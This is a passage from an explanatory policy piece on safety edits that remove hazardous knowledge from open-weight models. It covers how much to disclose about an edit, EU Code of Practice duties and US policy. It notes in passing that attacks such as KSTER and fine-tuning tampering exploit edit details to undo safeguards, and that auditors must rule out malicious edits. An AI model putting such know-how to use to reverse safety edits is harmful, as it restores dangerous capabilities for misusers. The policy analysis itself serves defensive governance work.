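If a developer discloses how it made an edit, other researchers can test it. Casper and colleagues argue that making open-weight models safer requires openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. But the details of an edit can also help an attacker, mainly when the edit changes a single fact, because attacks such as KSTER depend on those details.

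Disclosing exactly what the developer removed carries the greatest risk. A misuser would learn almost nothing new from a broad label such as "hazardous biology", but a list of specific techniques could point to the most dangerous ones, and a list of names would expose the people who asked for privacy. Auditors, however, need the exact targets to rule out a malicious edit, which favours giving them more detail than other readers.

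| Information | For the public | For regulators and vetted evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is an edit | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer made it | The general method and the results of tampering tests | The full settings and the matrices changed |
| What it removed | The broad subject | The exact targets, with access to the original |

### What official guidance requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers many of these questions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the underlying rules become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones.

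The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chairs who led the drafting assumed the rules would cover only about five to 15 companies, so the developer of a specialised biology model could fall outside them.

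The chapter has no separate rule for weight edits, but several of its commitments would apply to one:

- Safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the company plans to release the model.
- Tests must match the abilities of likely misusers. The company must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities.
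- Independent evaluators must generally get access to the version with the fewest safeguards. In the opening case, that would presumably be the private original.
- The company must protect unreleased weights until it publishes or securely deletes them, unless a more capable model is already public. Releasing the edited checkpoint would not end this duty for the original, and a leak of the original would make the edit pointless.

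The code also sets different disclosure rules for regulators and the public. Companies give the EU's AI Office a description of all their safeguards and the limitations of each. Where a public summary is necessary, they can leave out details whose publication would weaken the safeguards. The code is less suited to open weights when something goes wrong after release, because one of its remedies is to withdraw or recall the model, and companies can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

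The second update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models as immature, though it cites evidence that data filtering is more robust. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that malicious actors may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A developer who publishes the edited biology model and sells access to the original should therefore test whether attacks found on the edited model also work on the original.

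US policy has been more permissive. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks and act if they grew. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, August 2026) reported that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of new frontier models would exempt open-weight models made by US companies. If so, the review will not cover these models, even though developers can't withdraw them after release.
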